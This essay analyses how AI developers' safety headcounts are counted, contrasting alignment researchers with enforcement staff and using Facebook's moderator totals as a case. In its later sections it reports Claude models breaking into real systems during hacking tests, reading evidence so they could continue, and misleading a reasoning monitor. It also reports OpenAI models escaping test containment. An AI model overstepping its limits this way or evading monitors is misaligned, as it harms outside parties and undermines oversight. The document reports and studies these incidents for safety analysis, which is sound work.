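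The author acknowledges that treating every publication as equal is the study's biggest weakness. The method is close to useless for measuring operations staff. A reviewer who closes thousands of accounts in a year publishes nothing, and a report that took a team of investigators six months counts the same as a short blog post. A company's score would hardly change if it doubled its enforcement staff or dismissed them all.

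### Counting job advertisements

Job advertisements at least cover operations. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Sales and related work was the largest category at OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the previous year, its share of open roles had risen from 18% to 28% at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. Research made up 7% at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic. Denain and Hutcheson don't give a share for safety or for trust and safety.

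These results help explain why a safety share can be so low. In 2022, alignment researchers alone were about a tenth of OpenAI's staff. In 2026, by Olson's count, safety workers of every kind were 3.4% of the staff at four companies. The two figures cover different companies and different jobs, so they don't measure a change over time. But sales hiring on this scale would lower a company's safety share even if the company cut no safety staff.

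*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter post, covers vacancies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its author had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the companies' careers pages and sort the vacancies by function. The "Safety/Security" category combines AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, while alignment and interpretability roles are listed under research. Using the safety category to measure alignment work would therefore count fraud analysts and network engineers and leave out the alignment researchers.

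Anthropic had the most open safety roles of the three, including machine-learning engineers for its Safeguards team. OpenAI's safety vacancies were mostly in conventional security, and its alignment team wasn't advertising any jobs. The author links this to OpenAI's decision to dissolve its superalignment and AGI readiness teams.

That may be reading too much into a careers page. OpenAI had only seven research vacancies of any kind across ten named research teams. The author suggests that the teams were full, that they were hiring privately, or that the company had shifted its focus from research to products. The author leans towards the last explanation, because OpenAI was also advertising 31 jobs for engineers to build its products. But well-known researchers often get jobs through people they know, and a team with no advertised vacancies may have 50 people.

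The two studies also disagree on how many vacancies are in research and sales. Denain and Hutcheson count 21 chip-related roles as 3% of OpenAI's vacancies, so the company had around 700 in total, and 7% of that is about 50 research jobs. The newsletter found seven. It also put sales at about 40% of vacancies at both OpenAI and Anthropic, well above the Epoch AI figures. The studies cover different dates and may have classified similar jobs differently. For example, an engineer who installs a chatbot at a bank could count as sales or as engineering. Someone who designs abuse classifiers and also publishes papers on them would be even harder to classify.

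Neither study is presented as a measure of existing staff. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, a team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none. Staff turnover also makes vacancies a less reliable guide to a team's size and growth. A team of 100 reviewers that loses 30 people a year has to fill 30 jobs to stay the same size, and a team of 30 researchers that doubles in a year fills the same number.

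### Do operations staff outnumber alignment researchers?

None of these sources supports the claim that an AI developer has several times as many operations staff as alignment researchers, but they don't disprove it for 2026 either.

Combining two of the counts gives the nearest thing to evidence for the claim. Kolter said that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, and the 2025 field estimate gives the company 15 technical safety researchers. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 185 people, about twelve times the number of researchers. But the 185 would include the guardrail builders, model testers and others on Kolter's list, few of whom run enforcement from day to day. The estimate of 15 is also probably too low, and any researchers it misses are counted in the 185.

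Kolter's total doesn't show whether OpenAI has more operations staff or alignment researchers. The company could have 100 operations staff, 30 alignment researchers and 70 people in other safety jobs, or 40 operations staff, 80 alignment researchers and 80 people in other safety jobs.

The 2022 breakdown is firmer evidence, but only for that year. About 145 OpenAI employees were not researchers. Even if all of them had worked in trust-and-safety operations, they would have outnumbered the 30 alignment researchers by less than five to one. In fact they included engineers, lawyers, recruiters and managers, so the true ratio among employees must have been far lower. But OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and it now has many more users to police.

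Enforcement statistics don't show how many people do this work. The bans that Anthropic issued in the first half of 2026 might have needed between 10 and 950 people, depending on how much of the work software does. The field estimate gives Anthropic 40 technical safety researchers. On those numbers, the company could have anywhere from one person handling bans for every four researchers to about 24 for every researcher.

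Companies are vague about the size of their teams. OpenAI's "small team" for chats about planned violence and the dozen or so employees who reportedly discussed the Tumbler Ridge account dealt with one narrow, serious kind of case. OpenAI may have many more people working on spam and fraud.

Google and Meta are even harder to assess, because each runs some of the world's largest online platforms as well as developing AI. A company-wide trust-and-safety figure for either would consist largely of people who deal with videos, posts and advertisements. By the field estimate, Meta's superintelligence group has about five alignment researchers, so dividing Meta's company-wide figure by that number would give a very large ratio that mostly reflects the size of Facebook and Instagram. For Google, counting only Google DeepMind's own employees could give a figure that is too low. Denain and Hutcheson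 found that Google DeepMind's vacancies reveal little about sales, because Google's existing sales organisation handles the distribution of Gemini. Staff elsewhere in Google may well handle much of the enforcement for Gemini too, and a count of Google DeepMind would then miss them.

Almost any operations team at xAI would outnumber a safety team of two or three, but there is no count of operations staff at xAI or any other developer. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 vacancies at xAI for human data work, which includes labelling examples to train models. These workers may spend their days reading unpleasant material, as content reviewers do, but they produce training data and don't police users. They belong in a safety total only if their labels are for safety training.

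Other developers tend to outsource such labelling or hire for it less visibly, according to Denain and Hutcheson. If they also outsource the review of flagged accounts, the reviewers won't appear in company headcounts, LinkedIn searches for employees or careers pages. The claim that operations staff greatly outnumber researchers is most likely to be true of developers that rely on outside reviewers, but no AI developer appears to have said how many it uses.

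## How much does including operations staff change the total?

Adding operations staff can multiply a count of researchers several times over or barely change it. Companies and critics often express the result as a share of the workforce:

safety share = (researchers + operations staff counted) ÷ all staff

The word "counted" can mean different things, because whoever calculates the total decides which operations staff to include and how much of their time to count.

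A hypothetical developer has 5,000 employees, including 150 alignment researchers, 450 operations staff and, for simplicity, nobody in other safety jobs such as testing models before release. If only the researchers count, the safety share is 150 ÷ 5,000, or 3%. If the operations staff count too, it is 600 ÷ 5,000, or 12%. A critic could publish the 3% figure and the company the 12% figure, and both would be arithmetically correct.

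The 12% is four times the 3% because the developer has three operations staff for every researcher. In general, including operations staff multiplies a researchers-only figure by one plus the ratio of operations staff to researchers, whatever the size of the company. If OpenAI has 100 operations staff and 30 alignment researchers, the multiplier is about 4.3. If it has 40 operations staff and 80 alignment researchers, the multiplier is only 1.5.

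### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose the 450 operations staff spend half their time on work that few readers would call safety, such as helping customers locked out of their accounts. Counting only the other half gives 225 full-time equivalents, a total of 375 and a share of 7.5%. The choice of rule for splitting mixed jobs can therefore move the share by several percentage points.

Suppose the developer again counts its operations staff in full, and a contractor supplies another 1,000 reviewers. If the developer adds those reviewers only to the numerator, it gets 1,600 ÷ 5,000, or 32%. That isn't a true share, because the denominator leaves the reviewers out. With 5,000 outsourced reviewers, the same method would give 112%.

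Adding the 1,000 reviewers to both the numerator and the denominator gives 1,600 ÷ 6,000, or 26.7%. This is a legitimate share, but it is more than double the original 12%, even though the developer has added no employees. It may also be too high. If the developer uses another 1,000 contract workers for jobs like customer support and cleaning, they belong in the denominator too, and the share falls to 22.9%.

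Finally, including operations staff changes how much the safety workforce appears to grow. If the earlier developer with no contractors hires 450 more operations staff and no researchers over a year, its safety total rises from 600 to 1,050, and its safety share from 12% to 19.3%. It can truthfully announce that its safety workforce grew by 75%, but it still has 150 alignment researchers, and their share of the staff has fallen from 3% to about 2.8%.

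| Case | Counted as safety | All staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 150 | 5,000 | 3% |
| Researchers and operations staff | 600 | 5,000 | 12% |
| Half of operations time | 375 | 5,000 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 outsourced reviewers, top only | 1,600 | 5,000 | 32% |
| 1,000 outsourced reviewers, top and bottom | 1,600 | 6,000 | 26.7% |
| Operations staff double, research flat | 1,050 | 5,450 | 19.3% |

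The total's growth is the average of each group's growth, weighted by the group's starting size. Operations staff made up three quarters of the total, so doubling them was enough to raise it by 75%. To get the same growth from research alone, the developer would have needed 600 researchers, four times as many as it had. It could have lost half its researchers during the year and still reported growth of more than 60%.

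Doubling the enforcement staff may still have been the right decision if the number of users also doubled that year. The announcement misleads only readers who take "safety workforce" to mean researchers, but they can't tell from a single total which kind of staff the developer hired.

### Facebook's "safety and security" workforce

In November 2017, the social media company Facebook (now Meta) gave a very large safety total while under pressure over Russian use of its platform during the 2016 US election. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that about 10,000 people were working on "safety and security" and that Facebook would double that to 20,000 within a year to enforce its rules better and review advertisements.

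Facebook (2017) reported 23,165 employees at the end of September 2017. Anyone who divided the roughly 10,000 people working on safety and security by that figure would have concluded that 43% of the company did such work, and that the planned 20,000 would equal 86% of its workforce at the time.

JPMorgan analyst Douglas Anmuth noticed the problem during the call and asked whether all 10,000 were in the headcount, which they weren't. In the transcript, *META Q3 2017 Earnings Call* (2017), Facebook's chief financial officer, Dave Wehner, answered that the 10,000 included people who worked for partner companies and that "you can't compare the 10,000 to the 23,000 directly". Facebook's figures are a real example of what the invented developer's 32% illustrates.

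Wehner didn't say how many of the 10,000 worked for partners. If 7,000 did, for example, then only 13% of Facebook's own employees worked on safety and security. The accounts didn't help either, because they would list the spending under research, marketing and administration, with no separate line for safety. VentureBeat (2017) did mention in its report on the call that some of the next 10,000 people might work for partner businesses.

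Facebook then raised its figure several times. In July 2018 its vice president of operations gave a partial breakdown and updated it that December (Silver 2018, *Hard Questions*). Facebook gave its last total in September 2021, when it also announced that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since the 2016 election (Wagner 2021, *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts since 2016*). A few months later, Meta stated how many reviewers its partner companies employed.

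| Date | People working on "safety and security" | Content reviewers | Contractors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | About 10,000 | Not given | Included, number not given | Facebook |
| July 2018 | 20,000 (target for the year) | 7,500 | Included, number not given | Silver |
| December 2018 | Over 30,000 | About half | Included, number not given | Silver |
| October 2019 | Over 35,000 | Not given | Not specified | Wagner |
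| September 2021 | 40,000 | Not given | Included, number not given | Wagner |
| January 2022 | Not given | Over 15,000 at partner companies, plus some employees | Over 15,000 reviewers | Meta |

Reviewers account for much of the growth in 2018. Between July and December, their number rose from 7,500 to about 15,000, while the whole workforce grew from 20,000 to more than 30,000. On those figures, roughly three quarters of the new people were reviewers. The 20,000 was a target, so the true share could have been lower if the workforce had not yet reached it.

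The contractors' share is harder to determine. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report for New York University's Stern business school, found that outside vendors employed the "overwhelming majority" of the 15,000 people who moderated Facebook and Instagram. Facebook declined to give Barrett the percentage. Comparing Meta's 15,000 outsourced reviewers with the total of 40,000 announced four months earlier suggests that contractors made up at least about 37% of the total.

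They may well have made up much more. If all 15,000 reviewers in 2020 were contractors and everyone else in the October 2019 safety and security total of 35,000 was an employee, then 20,000 employees worked on safety and security. That would be 44% of Facebook's 45,000 full-time employees by Barrett's count, which is hard to believe of a company that makes its money from advertising. Either many of the 20,000 also worked for contractors, for example checking advertisements, or Facebook was counting people who spent only part of their time on safety.

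### What the critics said

One might expect critics to have called Facebook's number inflated. Mostly they complained that it was too small.

In March 2018, Lev-Ram (2018) pointed out in Fortune that Facebook's 20,000 specialists for 2.13 billion monthly users came to about one for every 100,000 accounts. But not all 20,000 were available to look at posts. With only the 7,500 reviewers that Silver reported a few months later, the ratio would have been one for every 284,000.

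Barrett made the same kind of comparison over time. Facebook had about one moderator per million users in 2013, one per 378,000 in 2016 and one per 160,000 in 2020. This is a real improvement, and a share of the workforce would have been a poor way to see it. The amount of abuse depends on how many people use a product, not on how many engineers and salespeople the company employs, so the number of users is the more natural thing to divide by when the people being counted are reviewers. (It works badly for alignment research, where one good result can apply to every copy of a model.)

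Barrett still thought 15,000 moderators was "grossly inadequate" and wanted Facebook to double the number and make them all employees. When Zuckerberg and other executives announced increases, they generally didn't mention that most moderators worked for other companies. Sarah Roberts, who studies content moderation at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Barrett that outsourcing was a way to achieve "plausible deniability", because it gave a vital job to people who "technically aren't even your employees".

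Around 2009, a dozen Facebook employees moderated content themselves, working from a single page of rules. By 2010, user reports were arriving faster than they could handle them, and Facebook turned to contractors, who were cheaper and quicker to hire. Dave Willner, one of the dozen, said there "wasn't much debate". An AI developer whose bans grow eightfold in half a year might want to outsource for the same reasons.

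Barrett argued that outsourcing made the work worse as well as less visible. Facebook expanded into countries such as Myanmar and Ethiopia without enough moderators who knew the languages, and people used the platform there to stoke ethnic and religious violence. Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that moderators made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculated that, at three million reviews a day, this would mean 300,000 mistakes a day.

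Early in the pandemic, Facebook's moderators could do much less of their usual work. In March 2020 the company sent them home and, fearing privacy and security breaches, didn't let most of them review posts there. Software took over much of the job, and some full-time employees reviewed the most sensitive posts, such as those about suicide. The software made mistakes, including flagging posts by volunteers who were sewing masks for doctors. Unless Facebook dropped the idle moderators from its count, its safety total would have been about as high that April as in February.

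Other critics were more concerned with the moderators themselves. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor with about 1,000 people moderating Facebook content in Phoenix. He described a trainee, one of the people counted in the 30,000, who had to watch a video of a man being stabbed to death, then left the room and cried until she had trouble breathing.

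### What the company said

Facebook defended both the outsourcing and the treatment of reviewers. Silver said that using a mix of employees, contractors and partner firms let the company cover every time zone and more than 50 languages. She also said every reviewer received at least 80 hours of live instruction, had access to counselling and had no quota. After the criticism in early 2019, the company's head of global operations acknowledged "misunderstandings and accusations" about the work and promised to hold partners to a high standard in supporting their staff (Osofsky, 2019, *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*).

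Facebook did disclose that its total included contractors. Wehner mentioned them when an analyst asked, Silver mentioned them in her post, and a spokesman confirmed in 2021 that the 40,000 included them. But more people see the number than the explanation. Wagner wrote in the first sentence of the article that Facebook has 40,000 "employees" working on safety and security, and explained only in the next paragraph that some of them are outside contractors. The article is accurate, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would think that all 40,000 were Facebook employees.

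Days earlier, The Wall Street Journal had used leaked documents to report that Facebook's researchers often identified serious problems on its services and that the company routinely failed to fix them. Having a workforce of 40,000 didn't address that criticism and arguably made it worse, since the company could hardly blame a lack of staff. Facebook's more relevant reply was that it now placed safety staff inside product teams so they could raise problems earlier.

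The Facebook case has limits as a warning about AI developers. Facebook's total didn't distinguish employees from contractors, or reviewers from other staff. But "safety and security" there meant protecting the platform and its users, so people were unlikely to think the 40,000 were scientists studying how to control advanced AI. An AI developer that counted the same way could unintentionally present reviewers as alignment researchers, because "safety" in its industry also commonly refers to that research.

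### Has an AI developer made a comparable claim?

No AI developer appears to have advertised a safety workforce the way Facebook did. The closest example is Kolter's testimony, which Field reported in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Of the teams Kolter listed, only the investigators are clearly operations staff, though people on the other teams may do some operations work.

Kolter gave his figure as a witness in a lawsuit, not in a blog post meant to impress the public, and unlike Zuckerberg in 2017, he named the teams. A total as low as 200 probably also leaves out any large group of outsourced reviewers that OpenAI may use. If OpenAI counted every contractor who looks at a flagged chat, as Facebook's method would, its total might well be higher. Kolter's total could therefore include too many people for someone interested in alignment research and too few for someone interested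 in misuse.

Olson, a columnist, produced the 3.4% figure to criticise the companies, so it doesn't help here. On the opening pages of its share prospectus, Anthropic cites its legal structure as evidence of its commitment to safety. It describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the public good against shareholders' interests, and it has a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and can choose a majority of the board. Those claims are about who has authority, so counting reviewers as safety staff can't inflate them.

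Executives also give numbers in interviews and recruiting talks, where they are easy to miss, so a comparable claim may exist. Facebook's example shows that a company can pad a safety total with operations staff, but present evidence does not show that this is an established practice among AI developers. A critic who accuses a developer of it needs to show which people the company counted.

That could change as developers go public. Zuckerberg announced the 10,000 figure on an earnings call because he wanted investors to know that safety spending would reduce profits, and other chief executives may want to make the same point. Analysts take part in these calls, though, and one of them may ask what Anmuth asked.

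### When a narrow count misleads

Leaving operations staff out can be just as misleading. The original invented developer has 150 researchers and 450 operations staff. An invented rival of the same size has 200 researchers and 20 operations staff. The rival looks better if only researchers are counted (4% against 3%) but much worse if both groups are (4.4% against 12%). If the two companies' chatbots are equally popular, someone worried about scams should probably prefer the original developer, but the researchers-only figure would lead them to choose the rival.

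If the rival has no public chatbot and sells only to a few dozen vetted businesses, twenty operations staff might be plenty. Counting operations staff tends to favour companies with many users to police, whether or not they police them well.

Counting only employees can cause the same error. In 2020 it would have excluded nearly all of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers, and a reader could have concluded that the company hardly moderated its platform. Barrett instead criticized Facebook for moderating badly and outsourcing the work, which calls for a different remedy.

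Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of how much work a researchers-only count leaves out. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that between 5% and 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Someone has to identify these customers, decide which of them to cut off, and stop them from coming back under another name.

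A share of revenue is a rough guide to the amount of work and a worse one to the amount of harm. A customer who breaks a single rule can bring in millions of dollars, while a scammer with a monthly subscription can ruin someone's life. Fried reported that some outside experts believe much of the money came from distillation, in which a customer sends a model an enormous number of queries and uses the answers to train another model. Catching that takes skilled investigators, but the victim is often Anthropic.

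## Does stopping misuse reduce the same risks as alignment research?

Stopping misuse and alignment research mostly reduce different risks, though some of the work helps with both. If a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the developer needs good filters and people who notice the attempt. Closing users' accounts won't help if a model deceives its own developer.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also traces the two dangers to different kinds of work. In his account, a developer's safeguards, and how it tests them, determine whether people can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He says the danger of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something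 looks wrong.

So the argument for counting misuse-prevention staff is that some of them reduce a different risk that could be just as severe, not that they do alignment research under another name.

### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety framework, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Misuse safeguards are a large part of both.

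Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals only with catastrophic risks. The first one it covers is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve protections that it already has:

- classifiers at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which screen conversations for help with these weapons
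- exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users, who might include vaccine researchers
- red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards to find weaknesses, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to do the same
- threat intelligence, to keep track of attempts to get round the safeguards
- security controls, which make the model harder to steal

Software does the screening, but staff do much of the rest, such as deciding whether a person who claims to be a vaccine researcher really is one. In its October 2024 plans for these protections, Anthropic proposed to vet such users on how trustworthy they were and how much good their project would do. It also planned to send cases that needed judgement to human reviewers and to update the classifiers regularly based on what its monitoring and testing found. An investigator who spots a new kind of misuse can therefore improve a filter that runs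 on every conversation.

A model reaches the second threshold if it could substitute for the few hundred specialists who can develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic plans to extend its protections to more types of request. It also plans to recommend ways for governments to detect such threats early, and those recommendations are a job for policy staff.

These protections are not strictly a condition for releasing a model. Before February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Under the recommendations, which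 are stricter than the company's own plans, a developer should be able to argue strongly that its models won't make lone users and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require limits on what the models do, quick action against people who break the usage policy, or both.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic does release its models with classifiers against them.

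OpenAI's promise is closer to a condition for release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company commits to not deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI defines High capability as enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm. "Critical" capability could open entirely new ones, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during development at that level. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

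In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore needed stronger safeguards to release it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the framework, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but calls the standard for High capability "super vague", because nobody outside can tell how much assurance would be enough. It makes the same complaint about the safeguards against misalignment. The details may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was on the way. She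 also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, a large investment in safety that wouldn't show up in any headcount.

Still, a developer that laid off its investigators and the people who vet trusted users would struggle to keep either company's promises, however many alignment researchers it employed. That is a good reason to count those staff, but a much weaker reason to count an analyst who closes spam accounts, because both frameworks are about severe harm.

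### Anthropic's pause on new releases

A company gives up little by making a promise in a policy document until it has to delay something. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which delayed some launches. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

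Amodei described two other delays in the same essay. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of a new model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson's article treats the release pause and the six-week delay as one decision, but only the release pause was about misuse classifiers.

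At one company, poor misuse filters delayed the release of finished models, and unfinished alignment and security work delayed the training of a new one. These delays make it hard to argue that either kind of work is optional. Amodei had reasons to present the company as careful, since it had gone public less than two weeks earlier, but delaying a launch also costs the company money.

The pause is poor evidence that safeguards work, though, because one of the leading developers had found its own classifiers inadequate for the models it was about to release. Hiring more account reviewers would not have fixed the problem quickly. Improving a classifier is mostly a job for engineers and safeguards researchers, even if reviewers' decisions provide training examples.

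### What investigators have stopped

Investigators have interrupted serious attacks, usually after the attackers had already done some damage.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's threat intelligence team detected a suspected state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage, with the model doing much of the hacking itself. The company published its account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), two months later. Anthropic stopped that group, but by September 2026 it was finding the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

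One of those later attackers was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's evidence fits with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known hacking group. The operators used AI at every stage, including building fake websites and sorting what they stole. The investigators identified more than 20 organisations the group attacked or planned to attack, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, defence bodies and companies that make drones.

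Anthropic disrupted the operation at some point between December 2025 and August 2026. Microsoft published its own findings on one of the group's methods in July 2026, and Anthropic's report followed on 10 September. By the time Anthropic acted, the group had:

- copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components
- stolen the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built
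- taken email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office
- copied more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies, from a government technology authority in North Africa

Enforcement succeeded in that the group lost access to Claude. But the group kept the stolen data, and Anthropic cannot stop it from switching to another company's model. No one knows how much more it would have stolen with Claude's help.

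Another problem is that attacks can finish before a reviewer sees them. Anthropic also disrupted several criminals whom it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one attack, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. A reviewer who opens the case the next morning is too late to prevent the three-hour attack, though perhaps not the 34-hour one. Detection may take much longer than a night. One attacker used an AI access key stolen from a victim for roughly three weeks.

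Automatic filters can act sooner. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against it, and all the cyberattacks in the report involved its other models. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of attacks the filters catch. Attackers may have preferred models that were cheaper or easier to get, and attacks that the filters missed might have left nothing for investigators to find.

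None of these cases was a catastrophe or close to one. It is much harder to establish whether enforcement prevents catastrophes, because outsiders see no biological attack whether a classifier prevented one or nobody was planning one. The argument for counting this work therefore has to rest partly on the size of the danger rather than on a record of attacks averted.

### When no user has broken a rule

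Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show what account enforcement can't do. In each, a Claude model broke into real computer systems during a test of its hacking skills. A partner company had built the tests, in which the model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional network. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

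Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it was unable to abandon the task.

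The people giving the instructions were testing the model for Anthropic, so no user had broken the usage policy and there was no account to close.

Reading the transcripts might not have revealed the problem either. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its view in September, after its researchers reran the model from different points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when given unmistakable proof. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task. They found no sign that any of the models had goals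 of their own beyond the exercise.

This is alignment research, and an investigator trained to catch fraud would struggle to get the same result. It also led to attempts to fix the problem. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that extra alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, which may explain part of the improvement.

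But 30% is still a lot, and the researchers never found a single root cause. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its alignment tests before release. Anyone who dismisses enforcement because it misses some problems should judge alignment research by the same standard.

#### Would the misuse filters have helped?

Defenders of misuse prevention can reasonably reply that Anthropic had switched off the relevant safeguards, as developers commonly do when measuring how well a model can hack. Anthropic later checked which of its defences would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth.

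| Defence | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught this behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for dangerous actions by coding agents | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that check the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught two, missed Mythos 5 |

The second row is the important one for counting. A classifier that stops criminals from hacking with Claude would also have stopped Claude from hacking by itself, because it detects the attack regardless of who initiated it. In the last row, by contrast, Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation misled a monitor that relied on the model's own reasoning.

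Three incidents are a very small sample, and Anthropic already knew what had happened in them. The results also include no false-alarm rate. A classifier that blocked every request related to computer security would get a perfect score on this test but be useless to people who defend networks. The overlap is also limited to misbehaviour that looks like misuse. A cyber classifier would not be expected to flag a coding assistant that deletes a failing test, or a model that secretly does poor work on research to make the research fail.

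The reply supports counting the engineers and researchers who build classifiers, but it gives little reason to count the people who review accounts and answer appeals. Anthropic's search for further incidents did resemble the reviewers' work, though. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

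#### Would better isolation have been enough?

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if its partner had cut the test systems off from the internet as intended. On that view, an engineer who checked the network settings would have done more to prevent them than an alignment researcher or a trust-and-safety analyst.

Two other incidents suggest that isolation is not enough on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model took unauthorised actions online. In an internal hacking test at OpenAI, models got past the controls meant to contain them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says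 that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for this test too.

Alignment research can also reduce misuse. Research that makes models follow their developers' intentions more reliably should make a model more likely to refuse help with weapons, if its developer forbids it, even when a user argues, lies or begs. But, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued, a model that is better at doing what its user wants may be more useful to a user who intends harm. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the model is trained to put the developer's or the user's wishes first.

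### Copied and openly released models

Enforcement works only while the developer or a cooperating partner is running the model. If someone steals a model's weights, or the developer publishes them, other people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see suspicious conversations or close accounts.

Distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers, creates a similar gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Anthropic's classifiers and investigators cannot control what people do with such copies.

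But staff can act before a model is copied. Investigators can cut off accounts that are distilling it, and security staff can make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry treat theft and misuse through a product as parts of the same problem. If developers keep the most dangerous models on their own servers, enforcement still covers those models, at least until a copy matches their capabilities.

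Once a developer openly releases a model, its enforcement team can do almost nothing about misuse, because users have their own copies. Before release, the developer can test the model for dangerous abilities and decide not to publish it. Alignment research does slightly better for open models because the behaviour the developer trained into the model is part of the released weights, although someone who has the weights can train it out again.

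A safety total could therefore mean different things at different companies. Two hundred enforcement staff can reduce misuse of all a developer's models if it serves them only through its own products, but if it publishes its best model's weights, the same staff would protect only the customers who use its own chatbot.

### Harms short of catastrophe

Most enforcement probably concerns much smaller harms than the safety frameworks do. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons. Even if it banned ten times as many accounts for cyber misuse that year as it analysed, that would be equal to less than 1% of the bans in those six months.

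The September 2026 report on misuse covers seven kinds of activity, only one of which is biological misuse. Others include scams and political influence campaigns, and one case involved a network of fake dating apps. These are the notable cases, so Anthropic's everyday enforcement presumably deals with even more mundane misuse.

Anthropic keeps such harms separate from catastrophes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company deals with lesser harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A critic who leaves the dating-app investigators out of a count of people working on catastrophic risk is therefore applying the company's own categories.

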